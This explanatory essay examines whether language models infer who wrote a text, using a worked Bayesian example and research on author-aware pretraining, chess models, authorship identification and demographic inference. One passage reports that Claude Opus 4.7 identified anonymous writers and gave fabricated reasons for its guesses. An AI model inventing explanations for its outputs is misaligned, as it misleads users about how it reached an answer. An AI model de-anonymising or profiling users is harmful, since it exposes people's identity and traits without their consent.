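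HU-Llama's better scores could come partly from the extra text it was trained on, so the researchers trained another copy of Llama on the same text without grouping it by author. When both models were given author history, HU-Llama did better on all eight tasks. But the other copy did better on reviews when it was given no history. Compared with that copy without history, HU-Llama with history led by only 0.2 to 1.2 points on reviews and about 4 points on occupation, and it scored lower on stance and sentiment.

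Ordinary Llama could also learn to use history without the special pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned it on each task with history included, its score on business reviews rose from 70.9 to 74.4, and it did better than HU-Llama on three of the four kinds of review. This suggests that a model with standard pretraining is poor at using an author's other texts but can learn to do so with modest further training. The researchers were able to train only about 0.17% of the model's weights, so they may have underestimated what author-based pretraining can do.

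They also put the history in a prompt to Llama's post-trained version, which improved three of the six single-text scores and lowered the other three. When the model was asked directly to estimate bloggers' ages, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.145 with the real ages, compared with about 0.85 for the classifier that used the base model. The comparison is uneven because the classifier learned from thousands of bloggers of known age, while the prompted model had no such examples. Still, it shows that a model can hold a lot of information about an author without using it well in its answers.

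Soni and colleagues are right that shuffling removes a source of information about authors, but "universal author" is a misleading name for what remains. When only one document is available, a model makes no mistake by ignoring the author's other work. As it reads, it can still narrow its predictions from the whole population to people who write like the author. The 2023 paper itself says that models contain many personas and can adopt a particular one with the right prompt. Shuffling is a problem when a person's other writing is available and the model hasn't learned to use it.

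A single document can also reveal a lot about its author. *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification* (2026) tested systems that decide whether the same person wrote two pieces of fan fiction. One system that read at most 512 tokens of each story reached an F1 of 0.88 out of 1, and systems that could read more did better. The results suggest that a system can learn a useful representation of an author's style from each text separately. These systems were trained specifically for the task, so their success shows that the clues are in the text, but a language model may not detect all of them.

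*AuthBench* (2026) tested many models on recognising authors across languages and genres without extra training, and found the problem far from solved, especially for short documents. Half the tweets in Soni and colleagues' sentiment data had 16 words or fewer, which gives a model very little evidence about the author. An author's history should help most with such short texts, but the sentiment and stance data couldn't test this properly because it included no earlier tweets from most authors.

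## What the training objective rewards, worked through with numbers

A small example lets us calculate exactly how much a few words reveal about their writer and how far a model should change its predictions in response. Suppose everyone sends the same number of emails and ends each one with either "Best" or "Cheers". Seventy per cent of people are Best-writers, who sign "Best" 80% of the time and "Cheers" 20%. The other 30% are Cheers-writers, who sign "Best" 10% of the time and "Cheers" 90%.

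### The forecast with the lowest loss

Suppose a model has to predict the sign-off of an email with no clue about who wrote it. People who usually sign "Best" send 70% of the emails and use "Best" in 80% of them, which makes up 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of all emails. People who usually sign "Cheers" send the other 30% and use "Best" in 10% of them, which adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%. So 59% of emails end with "Best" and 41% with "Cheers".

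The table gives the average loss for five possible forecasts, measured in bits (using logarithms to base 2). A model loses one bit when it gives the true token a probability of 50%, the same penalty as the 0.69 in the earlier examples, which used natural logarithms.

| Probability the model gives "Best" | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2.73 |
| 80% | 1.14 |
| 59% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
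| 10% | 2.02 |

A forecast of 80% for "Best" exactly matches how often most people use it, but its average loss is higher than that of a 50% forecast, because 41% of emails end in "Cheers" and the loss on each of those is 2.32 bits. A forecast near 100% does even worse. The loss is lowest at 59%, even though nobody in the example signs "Best" 59% of the time.

This holds for any set of tokens. If *p*(*y*) is how often token *y* really comes next in some context, and *q*(*y*) is the probability the model gives it, the average loss splits into two parts:

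$$-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first part, *H*(*p*), is the entropy, the loss of a perfect forecast. It depends only on how varied the writers are, so the model can't reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from *q* differing from *p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The loss is therefore lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies for that context.

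A model that gave "Cheers" less than its 41% would have a higher loss, and training would push the probability back up. This is a problem for the argument in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that the training loss itself suppresses marginal expressions.

Some other training penalties do reward predicting an average. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) discusses systems that must predict a single point in a space of meanings, where the penalty is the squared distance from the right answer. When several continuations are plausible, the best prediction is their mean. In the coriander survey, squared error would reward answering 4, a rating nobody gave, while cross-entropy rewards putting half the probability on 1 and half on 7.

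### A weighted sum over possible authors

Now suppose the context also contains an earlier email from the same person, signed "Cheers". Out of 1,000 people, 700 are Best-writers, and 140 of them would have signed that email "Cheers". Of the 300 Cheers-writers, 270 would have. So 410 people fit the evidence and 270 of them, or 66%, are Cheers-writers. The best forecast for the next email combines the two types in those proportions: 0.66 × 90% plus 0.34 × 20%, which gives "Cheers" a probability of about 66%. (The two 66% figures are a coincidence.)

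Written out for any number of authors, the calculation is:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\; p(y \mid a, x)$$

Here *x* is the context, *y* is a possible next token and *a* is a possible author. The term *p*(*y* | *a*, *x*) is the probability that author *a* would write *y* after that context. The weight *p*(*a* | *x*) is the probability that *a* is the one writing, given the context. The sign Σ means adding up over all possible authors. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

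$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{p(a)\; p(x \mid a)}{\sum_b p(b)\; p(x \mid b)}$$

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability that the author is *a* before the model has read any of the context, and *p*(*x* | *a*) is how likely *a* is to write that context. The denominator sums the same product over every author *b*, so the weights add up to 1.

Each additional "Cheers" multiplies the odds that the person is a Cheers-writer by 4.5, because Cheers-writers use it 90% of the time and Best-writers use it 20% of the time.

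| Earlier sign-offs, all "Cheers" | Probability of a Cheers-writer | Forecast for "Cheers" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 41% |
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 83% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% |

The forecast approaches 90% but goes no higher. If the person has signed one email "Best" and one "Cheers", there is an 81% chance that they are a Best-writer. The chance is that high because Best-writers were more common to begin with and "Best" is the stronger clue, being eight times as likely from a Best-writer as from a Cheers-writer.

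The same objective therefore rewards the population blend when the context reveals little about the writer and something close to an individual forecast when it reveals a lot. Much of the theoretical disagreement between the individual and aggregate views disappears once their proponents specify how much context the model has read.

Xie, Liang and colleagues introduced this way of thinking about language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) to explain why GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its context. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it completed "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody had trained it on lists like that. They proposed that each training document has a hidden "concept", such as being a short biography, which the model must infer to continue the document sensibly, and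 that the model infers a concept from the examples in the same way.

A concept in their theory can be a genre, a subject or a format as well as an author, and real text mixes all of these. The theory also assumes that the model fits its training data exactly. In their experiments on a small artificial dataset, larger models learned better from examples than smaller ones even when both had the same pretraining loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine how well a model learns from examples.

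The mixture formula gives the best probabilities but doesn't specify how a network calculates them. A model could reach 66% without containing anything that corresponds to a list of authors. However, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect some trace of the mixture weights inside the network. It starts from a nearly identical formula and proves that, under certain conditions, a network's internal numbers approximate a linear transformation of the logarithms of the weights on the hidden concepts. The conditions include enough data, a flexible enough network and successful training, so experiments are needed to find out whether the result applies to a particular model's representation of the author it is predicting.

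### How much knowing the writer is worth

Even a model given the writer's type couldn't predict every sign-off, because neither type always uses the same one. Its average loss would be 0.72 bits on Best-writers and 0.47 on Cheers-writers, or 0.65 overall. The best forecast without the writer's type has an average loss of 0.98 bits, so that information saves about 0.33 bits per sign-off.

A model can get most of this saving without being given the type. The next table averages over everyone and every combination of earlier sign-offs.

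| What the model has to go on | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 |
| One earlier sign-off | 0.84 |
| Two earlier sign-offs | 0.77 |
| Three earlier sign-offs | 0.73 |
| The writer's type | 0.65 |

One earlier sign-off provides 40% of the possible saving, and three provide about three quarters. Earlier sign-offs help only if they are in the context. During pretraining they often aren't, because developers shuffle a person's documents.

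Not knowing who wrote a document can add at most log₂(1/*p*(*a*)) bits to a model's total loss on it. This is because the weighted sum always includes the true author, so it gives the text at least *p*(*a*) times the probability the true author would give it. For a Cheers-writer the limit is 1.74 bits, however many emails she sends. For one author among a million equally common ones it is about 20 bits, or 0.04 bits per token over a document of 500 tokens. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of research on how models learn from their context, reports a bound of this form, the logarithm of the number of sources divided by the length of the context.

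By this calculation, a one-in-a-million writer adds only about 18 bits more to the model's total loss, over everything she writes, than a Cheers-writer does. But the calculation assumes that the model already has accurate probabilities for what each author would write, including her, so it doesn't apply if the model hasn't learned her habits.

### How much context a model needs

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) works out both parts of this problem, recognising a source and learning its habits, for an artificial language simple enough to solve mathematically. A computer generates each document by picking one of *D* topics at random and drawing every token independently from that topic's fixed word probabilities. If each topic is an author, this is the email example with more authors and a larger vocabulary.

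If a model knows all the topics, the weight it should put on any wrong topic shrinks exponentially as the document gets longer. The context it needs to recognise the right topic therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of topics. Going from 32 topics to 8,192 makes the number of topics 256 times as large, but its logarithm only 2.6 times as large.

Singling out one author from a thousand equally likely ones takes about 10 bits of evidence. It takes about 20 bits for a million authors and 30 for a billion. If each token supplied a tenth of a bit, the model would need about 100, 200 and 300 tokens respectively.

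The tenth of a bit is an invented rate, and the real one varies enormously. In the email example, a Cheers-writer's sign-off gives an average of 1.65 bits of evidence distinguishing her from a Best-writer. The topics in Cagnetta and Christensen's language also differ a lot, because the computer chooses their word probabilities at random. But real people share most of their language, and a recipe for boiled rice may contain almost no evidence about who wrote it. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* splits each prediction into two factors. The first is common to all documents and makes "nice" more likely than "cat" after "Yesterday, the weather was". Only the second, which changes from document to document, can help identify the writer.

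Two people who write almost identically might never come apart, however much they write, but then confusing them hardly raises the loss.

The second half of the problem is predicting a source that the model has never seen. Here the best method in Cagnetta and Christensen's language is to count. If a word has appeared *c* times among the first *t* tokens, and the vocabulary has *K* words, the best forecast for that word is

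$$\frac{c+1}{t+K}$$

In the email example *K* is 2, so after three sign-offs that were all "Cheers", counting gives a forecast of 4/5, or 80%. A model that had learned the two types would forecast 88%. Learning the types lets the model adapt after fewer emails, but limits it to those types. Suppose someone outside both groups always signs "Cheers". After twenty emails, the counting forecast is 95% and still rising, while the two-type model's forecast stays at 90%.

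Cagnetta and Christensen trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, and found both behaviours. A transformer trained on 32 topics predicted new documents on those topics almost perfectly, but did worse on unfamiliar topics than if it had given every word the same probability. It had memorised the 32 topics and treated every document as if it came from one of them. With 8,192 topics, a transformer learned to count instead, and did equally well on old and new topics. The counting method is simpler, so it appears first in training when there are many topics. Given enough further training data, the transformers memorised the topics and lost the counting method.

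The formulas also give the amount of text a model needs from each source. With a vocabulary of 32 words, getting within 0.014 bits per token of a perfect forecast takes about 1,550 tokens from that source. If those tokens were in the training data, the model needs only a short context to identify the source and use what it learned about it. If they weren't, the context itself has to contain about 1,550 tokens. This number shouldn't be applied to people, because real vocabularies are thousands of times larger and real authors have a lot in common. But the distinction between learning about a source in training and learning about it from the context does apply. A model might predict a famous columnist because it learned her habits in training, and an unknown blogger only because several of his posts are in the context.

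### When the software picks the words

So far the model has only produced probabilities, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against describing this as predicting "the next best word". The choice of a word comes afterwards and depends on the temperature.

With no context, the optimal forecast gives "Best" a 59% probability. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 67%, and at 0.1 to 97%. With greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most likely token, every email ends with "Best", even though the model gives "Cheers" exactly the right probability.

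Context still matters under greedy decoding. After one earlier "Cheers", the most likely token becomes "Cheers", so the output switches from "Best" to "Cheers". It then exaggerates the person's habit by using "Cheers" every time, when a real Cheers-writer signs "Best" one time in ten.

Over a longer text, greedy decoding can also produce a voice that hardly anyone has. Suppose a writer makes twenty separate choices of style, such as whether to use contractions or semicolons, and 60% of people make the same choice on each one. If the choices are independent, only about one person in 27,000 makes the majority choice on all twenty. A model that always picks the most likely option would write like that person. In practice such habits are related, so the real figure would be less extreme, but greedy decoding is one way that a model that has learned the whole population accurately can still produce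 an aggregate voice.

For questions with a right answer, following the majority can be an advantage. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in human games from the chess site Lichess. They limited each model's training data to games between players below a certain rating. The data included the moves and results but not the ratings. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not outperform the players they had learned from.

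A model that reproduces the blend of players exactly will choose moves that are, on average, as good as the players' average, so it can't play better than the best of them. But weak players often blunder in different ways. In a given position, one may overlook a threat to the queen and another may give away a pawn, while a fair number find the good move. No single blunder is as common as the good move, so the likeliest move is better than what most of the players would choose. A low temperature makes the model favor the likeliest move, which Zhang and colleagues describe as taking a majority vote.

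The vote mattered most in a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some. The vote also helps only when the voters disagree. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random mistakes.

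Their proof that the blend can't beat its best member assumes that every player is equally likely to be the one moving, whatever the position, whereas the weights in the mixture formula change with the context. Zhang and colleagues noted that dropping this assumption might let a model beat its sources without lowering the temperature. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues examined this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), training GPT-2 on paragraphs of invented facts from simulated experts. In one experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding, but only around 20% at a temperature of 1. About twenty experts agreed on each correct answer, while the wrong answers were scattered.

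In another experiment, each expert knew particular subjects and wrote mostly about those. The context then indicates which expert is probably writing, much as a comment about contract law probably comes from a lawyer. With enough experts who kept to their subjects, the model could reach high accuracy even when each expert knew only a small part of the material. This approach can also correct mistakes that most people share, which voting can't.

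Abreu and colleagues conclude that a language model is trained to mimic a group of people rather than one person. That describes their experiments well, since the training paragraphs didn't identify their writers. But the same objective produces different behaviour when the context identifies the writer more precisely. Maia-2, a chess model that predicts human moves, receives the player's rating along with the position. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder for a weak player and the best move for a strong one.

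The model doesn't seem to lose its understanding of the position when it predicts a weak player. Simple classifiers could identify 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal numbers with about 96% accuracy at every rating. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns those numbers into moves, to choose the best move. In the lowest rating band, the model's success rate in these positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

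Zhang and colleagues' ChessFormer models and Maia-2 all learned from human games, but ChessFormer averages out blunders while Maia-2 predicts them. Blunders are noise for someone who wants a strong chess partner, but they are a large part of what someone would need to predict about how Alice will play tonight. Maia-2 groups players into only 11 rating bands, though, so it would give the same answer for two people in the same band. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) goes a step closer to individuals. It combines several chess networks, each trained on one grandmaster's games, with a component that chooses between them according to the game so far. This system played better than an equally large one whose parts had trained on randomly shuffled games, so keeping each player's games together preserves useful information. The comparison measured playing strength, not whether the system predicted the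 right grandmaster's moves.

### Why real models fall short of the best forecast

Only a perfect learner would reach the lowest possible loss, and real networks approximate one. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how close they get, using artificial sources for which the best forecast can be calculated. One test closely resembles the email example. Each sequence came from a coin that landed on heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and a small transformer trained on such sequences had to predict the next toss. A second transformer had trained on coins with every possible bias. On the same test sequences, the first transformer's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The exact calculated saving from knowing that there are only two kinds of coin is 2.290 bits.

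The transformers had more trouble when the useful pattern was hidden. In one language, each token stood for a pair of symbols that followed separate rules, and the code changed with every document. After 1,024 tokens, networks with two layers still had an extra loss of about 0.14 bits per token, slightly worse than a calculation that ignored the hidden structure. Networks with eight layers and more training reached 0.040, close to the optimum of 0.038. We would expect this from Kulveit's point about limited networks.

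The best forecast for the training data can be a poor one for other data. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on sources that never changed, then switched the source partway through a test document without any signal. Hundreds of tokens later, the transformer was still losing an extra 0.35 bits per token, almost exactly the calculated amount, because it still treated the old source's tokens as evidence about the new one. A model trained only on single-author documents would make the same mistake with an email that quotes somebody else. The web contains many quotations and replies, so real models have many chances to learn that the writer can change.

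A second limit comes from averaging the loss over all the training text. Suppose one author wrote a billionth of that text, and learning her habits would save half a bit on each of her tokens. The average loss would fall by 0.0000000005 bits. An improvement that saved a millionth of a bit on every token, perhaps by handling commas slightly better, would lower it 2,000 times as much. A network with limited capacity will therefore learn about commas first. If the model had already learned her habits, her rarity would add at most about 30 bits to its total loss on a document of any length, but her rarity also makes the model less likely to learn them.

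McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, found a related bias towards common text in older models. They asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written in a simple cipher. It got 51% right when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. They used plain requests and noted that methods such as step-by-step reasoning can greatly improve accuracy, so the figures don't measure what today's models can do. But the results suggest that a model can favour what people usually write even when the context calls for something else. A model predicting an unusual person could make the same kind of error.

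More data and larger networks should reduce both of these problems. They can't supply information that was never in the text. People choose their words partly because of things they don't write down, such as who is in the room or how the last meeting went. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove a limit of this kind for working out what a speaker means. One of their examples, from Wittgenstein, is a builder who shouts "Slab!" and means "Bring me the stone slab." They split the uncertainty about meaning into two parts:

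$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

*M* is what the speaker means, *U* is the utterance and *C* is the situation, which includes who is speaking, where they are and what they said before. The left side is how uncertain a listener remains after hearing only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if the listener also knew the situation, which is usually small. The second term is how much knowing the situation would reduce the uncertainty. A system that receives only the words cannot remove this second part, however much text it has learned from.

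Their limit is about meanings rather than next words, and a chatbot with access to the earlier conversation already has some of *C*. But the same reasoning applies to the email example. Even when the writer's type is known, a model's loss is 0.65 bits per sign-off. Some of that loss might come from chance, and some from whether the writer likes the recipient, which a model could infer only from signs in the writing.

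An experiment on reading aloud shows how a model can seem good at predicting people while missing what is individual about them. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) compared predictions of which words two readers would stress in the same text. The two readers matched each other on 64.2% of words. A model given only the text agreed with each reader more often than that, matching one on 67.4% of words and the other on 70.6%. Models given a recording of one reader matched that reader on about 80% of words, but the other reader on only about 66%. The sample was small, but the text model's result is what we would expect from a good forecast of people in general. In the email example, two people picked at random choose the same sign-off 52% of the time, while a program that always answers "Best", using no information about either person, matches each of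 them 59% of the time.

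## Whether models work out who is writing

To show that a model has worked out who is writing, an experiment has to rule out the possibility that the model is only good at predicting people in general. What the model has worked out also matters. It might recognise an author whose published work it saw in pretraining. It might sort a stranger into a type, such as weak chess players or native speakers of English. Or it might pick up from the context what distinguishes one stranger from others of the same type. Each would improve the weights in the mixture formula, but a model that is excellent at recognising columnists might still identify only a stranger's type.

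### Predicting people from their own posts

In *Limits to Predicting Online Speech Using Large Language Models*, Remeli, Hardt and Williamson (2024) measured how well four base models predicted posts by 5,102 people on Twitter (now X). The paper was last revised in January 2026, but it uses the older models GPT-2, Falcon, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights.

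For each person, the researchers set aside 250 posts and measured the models' loss on them, both with no context and with earlier posts in the context. The earlier posts came from random people, from the fifteen accounts the person mentioned most often, or from the person themselves. The fifteen accounts stand in for the person's friends, though some presumably belong to celebrities or football clubs.

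The experiment is useful because the random posts show how much of the gain comes from having more tweets in the context. Soni and colleagues' early test on a small model couldn't separate out that effect. Any further gain comes from the person or their circle.

The four models divide text into tokens differently, so Remeli and colleagues converted each loss into bits per character:

$$\text{bits per character} = \frac{\text{average loss per token}}{\ln 2 \times \text{average characters per token}}$$

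With no context, the models needed between 1.5 and 2 bits per character to predict a person's posts. For all four models, random people's posts as context lowered the figure, friends' posts lowered it further, and the person's own posts lowered it most. With the person's own posts, the largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, reached 1.12 bits, on average about 0.42 less than with no context. At 1.5 bits per character, predicting a five-letter word and the space after it is like choosing among about 500 equally likely options, compared with about 100 at 1.12 bits.

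The researchers also calculated effect sizes. They took the drop in loss for each person, averaged it over everybody, and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the drop varied between people. The results for the largest model were:

| Posts in the context | Effect compared with no context | Effect compared with random people's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random people's | 2.5 | – |
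| Friends' | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| The person's own | 3.1 | 2.3 |

Switching from friends' posts to the person's own had an effect size of 1.8. Anything above 0.8 is conventionally considered large, but this kind of effect size measures how consistent the gain is across people, so the gain itself can still be small. If the gains followed a bell curve, about 96% of people would be easier to predict from their own posts than from their friends'.

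Some of the gain came from learning what tweets look like, which has little to do with anyone's personality. Predictions of the symbol "@", which introduces the name of another account, benefited most from random people's posts. When the researchers deleted all mentions of accounts and hashtags, the benefit of context for the largest model shrank by about 20% for random people's posts, 4% for friends' posts and 7% for the person's own. The drop was much larger in Falcon, where the effect of a person's own posts fell from 2.1 to 0.4 and the other kinds of context made predictions worse.

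Remeli and colleagues also trained two of the models on ten million tweets to teach them the format. After that, posts in the context helped GPT-2 little or not at all, and only Llama 3 still benefited from a person's own posts. The researchers then trained this version of GPT-2 further on the posts instead of putting them in the context. The person's own posts again helped most, followed by friends' posts and then random people's. An equal mix of the person's and their friends' posts was not significantly better than the person's posts alone. So the posts did contain information about the person, but GPT-2, a small model, needed extra training to use it, much as Llama did with author history in Soni and colleagues' experiments.

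Remeli and colleagues conclude that people's posts remain surprisingly hard to predict, and say their findings don't support the worry that language models have made individual expression predictable. Without context, GPT-2 was worse at predicting most of the 5,102 people than the accounts of Yahoo Finance, CNBC and Stocktwits.

But a high loss is weak evidence about how much a model has learned about someone. As in the email example, even the best possible forecast has some loss, and nobody knows how much for tweets. Even a sister would struggle to predict the tweets of someone who posts about whatever happened on the bus. The models tested are also far behind current ones. The researchers wanted to include GPT-4, but OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the top five tokens.

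The gap between a person's own posts and their friends' is more informative. The models had probably seen few of these tweets in training, so the gap is evidence that they can pick up something particular to a stranger. That may just be the subjects a person keeps mentioning, such as a dog, a team or a podcast. The experiment doesn't separate these from a way of writing or thinking.

### Naming the author

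A model may recognise a published author without any earlier posts in the context. By 2024, the base version of GPT-4 had named a prolific pseudonymous essayist from a 300-word comment, with 92% confidence.

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper described a case in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from her unpublished draft about the television series *Servant of the People* and asked who had written it. Claude named her. She had turned off the chatbot's memory, and it gave the same answer on a friend's computer. ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, two other writers with large online followings.

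Piper acknowledged that the passage is obviously the start of a political column, which leaves far fewer likely authors, so she tried other kinds of writing. Claude also identified her as the author of a report on a pupil's schoolwork, a film review, a college application essay from fifteen years earlier, and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. The reasons it gave were often nonsense, such as a claim that people in the effective altruism movement famously love the film she had reviewed. Piper thinks the model responds to tiny habits of style and makes up an explanation afterwards.

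Claude failed to identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names, but its wrong guesses were often people those friends knew well, including Piper herself. She suggests that people pick up habits of style from their social circles. Claude seems to have found the right circle and then named its best-known members, which is roughly what we would expect from a model that has learned a type of writer but has learned to recognize only a few individual writers of that type.

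The wrong guesses also affect how much the correct ones prove. If Claude answered "Kelsey Piper" for anything that sounded like her circle, it would be right every time she tested it on her own writing. One reader of the article suspected something similar. Piper has played this guessing game with chatbots before, so a model trained on her accounts of it might treat her as a likely answer whenever anyone asks it to identify an author. Her prior probability would then be high enough that a slight resemblance in the text would be sufficient. Testing this would require counting how often Claude names Piper for passages that other people wrote.

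When another reader tried to repeat Piper's result, the chatbot first guessed Scott Alexander and Matthew Yglesias. Most of its guesses were on a list of writers the reader had saved in its settings. After the reader deleted the list, the chatbot repeatedly named Piper.

The result in *Claude knows who you are*, a blog post from the same month, is harder to explain as a favoured guess. The blogger, who claims to be one of the most minor personalities on the internet, wrote two new paragraphs about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move. Claude reliably named the blogger as the writer, even though the blogger had hardly ever mentioned the sport in public. But within about a day the success rate fell from roughly 90% to 15%, and the blogger couldn't work out why.

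When other people tried the test on their own writing, models identified some of them from a few paragraphs, some only when the subject gave them away, and some not at all. People who are correctly identified are more likely to write about it, so the published cases probably exaggerate the success rate. One Finnish writer found that Claude ranked him first for each of five recent posts, but that its other guesses were always people from or near the same online community, including some who write very differently. A second Finn in that community said Claude kept attributing his writing to the first, who is better known.

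The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, refused such requests more often, and when it did guess, it never named the jiu-jitsu blogger. Another writer found that it recognised one of their passages but missed a second that Opus 4.7 had got right. Post-training may have taught the newer model not to answer even when it can, or the model may be worse at the task. It is hard to tell which from outside.

Opus 4.7 seems to have recognised some authors from a few hundred words. The evidence is messy, but a tendency to guess a particular name can't easily explain all the correct answers. This fits what Cagnetta and Christensen found with artificial topics, where a model needed only a short context to identify a source it had learned in training. These results are weak evidence of how models treat the vast majority of people, who have published almost nothing.

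### Guessing a stranger's traits

A model can't identify most writers by name, but it may still be able to guess traits such as their gender or education. In 2024, researchers gave GPT-3.5 essays of about 300 words from old dating profiles and asked it about the writers. It got their gender right 86% of the time. On ethnicity and education, it did much better than a forecast based only on how common each group was. It did no better than that forecast on sexual orientation or on whether the writer was over thirty.

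People write dating profiles to describe themselves, so these essays were unusually full of clues. Accuracy on gender fell to about 80% for school essays on set topics.

Someone asking a chatbot for help may reveal much less. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,500 paid participants, who had also answered questions about themselves. The researchers had Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model, guess the user's group for seven traits from each conversation. They compared its guesses with a rule that always picks the most common group. The scores below are similar to the percentage of correct guesses.

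| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always picking the commonest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the rule on only two traits, and one of them, English proficiency, shows directly in a person's grammar and spelling. It did no better than random guessing on education. It also heavily favoured common groups, choosing "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often.

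Neplenbroek and colleagues then tested whether a user's group affected the advice a model gave. They added questions, such as what salary to ask for in a particular job, to the end of each conversation and tested three smaller models. Where a model's recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between two groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

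Most of this variation came from what the user had been talking about. Earlier talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while talk of budgets or job hunting lowered it. One comparison used Google's Gemma 3, and the figures are the average difference between its recommendations to two users:

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
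| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic made a difference of over $170, and changing the group at most $25. But a model can still treat two groups differently without working out who belongs to which, because the groups may talk about different topics. Younger people, for example, talk to chatbots about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations.

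The experiment doesn't establish that models can't profile strangers. A short exchange about abortion may contain almost no evidence of whether the user is married, and there were no human guessers to show how much evidence there was. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier work in which models guessed traits from social media posts almost as well as humans did. They also ran Kimi with its step-by-step reasoning turned off to save computing costs. Demographic labels are also a crude measure of what a model has inferred about someone. A model might detect that a user writes long sentences and distrusts doctors without being able to infer her age.

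### A chess model that estimates skill

Age and religion often make little difference to a person's next word, so inferring them may do little to improve a model's predictions. Skill matters much more to a chess player's next move, and Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether a model would learn to estimate a player's skill without being told that skill exists.

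Karvonen trained small language models on 16 million Lichess games, each written as a string of characters recording the moves, to predict the next character. Unlike Maia-2, these models were given only the moves and not the players' ratings. Karvonen then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to predict whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time with the larger model and 69.3% of the time with a network of the same size whose weights were still random, so just over half of the improvement over chance came from training.

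The probe never had to classify players rated between 1550 and 2050, which made its task easier. When Karvonen had a probe predict the rating itself, the average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network. An error of 150 points is quite large, given that most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900.

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but the network might not use it. Karvonen therefore changed the model's estimate of the player's skill to see whether its play changed too. He averaged the model's internal numbers separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted one average from the other. He could then add the difference to the model's internal numbers while it played.

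The effect was clearest in games that began with twenty random moves. Without any change, the model scored 16.7% in these games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, and adding the skill numbers raised its score to 43.2%. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like those of bad players, so the model predicts more bad moves. His probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skilled, which supports this explanation. In games from the normal starting position, adding the numbers raised the score only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting them cut it to 11.9%.

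This is strong evidence that training on next-token prediction alone can teach a model to estimate something about an author and use the estimate. The model may be tracking how well White has played in this game, not how good White usually is, though for predicting the next move these are nearly the same. Either way, it classifies an unfamiliar player by skill. A cautious player and a reckless player of equal strength would get the same skill estimate, and Karvonen didn't test whether the model tells them apart.

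### Reading the user from a chatbot's activations

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to a 13-billion-weight chatbot version of Llama 2 to look for information about its user.

Few conversations come with known facts about the user, so the researchers used language models to generate 13,900, each with an imaginary user from a particular age, gender, education or wealth group. They then trained probes to predict the user's group from Llama's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading. On conversations not used in training, the probes were 94% to 98% accurate, depending on the trait.

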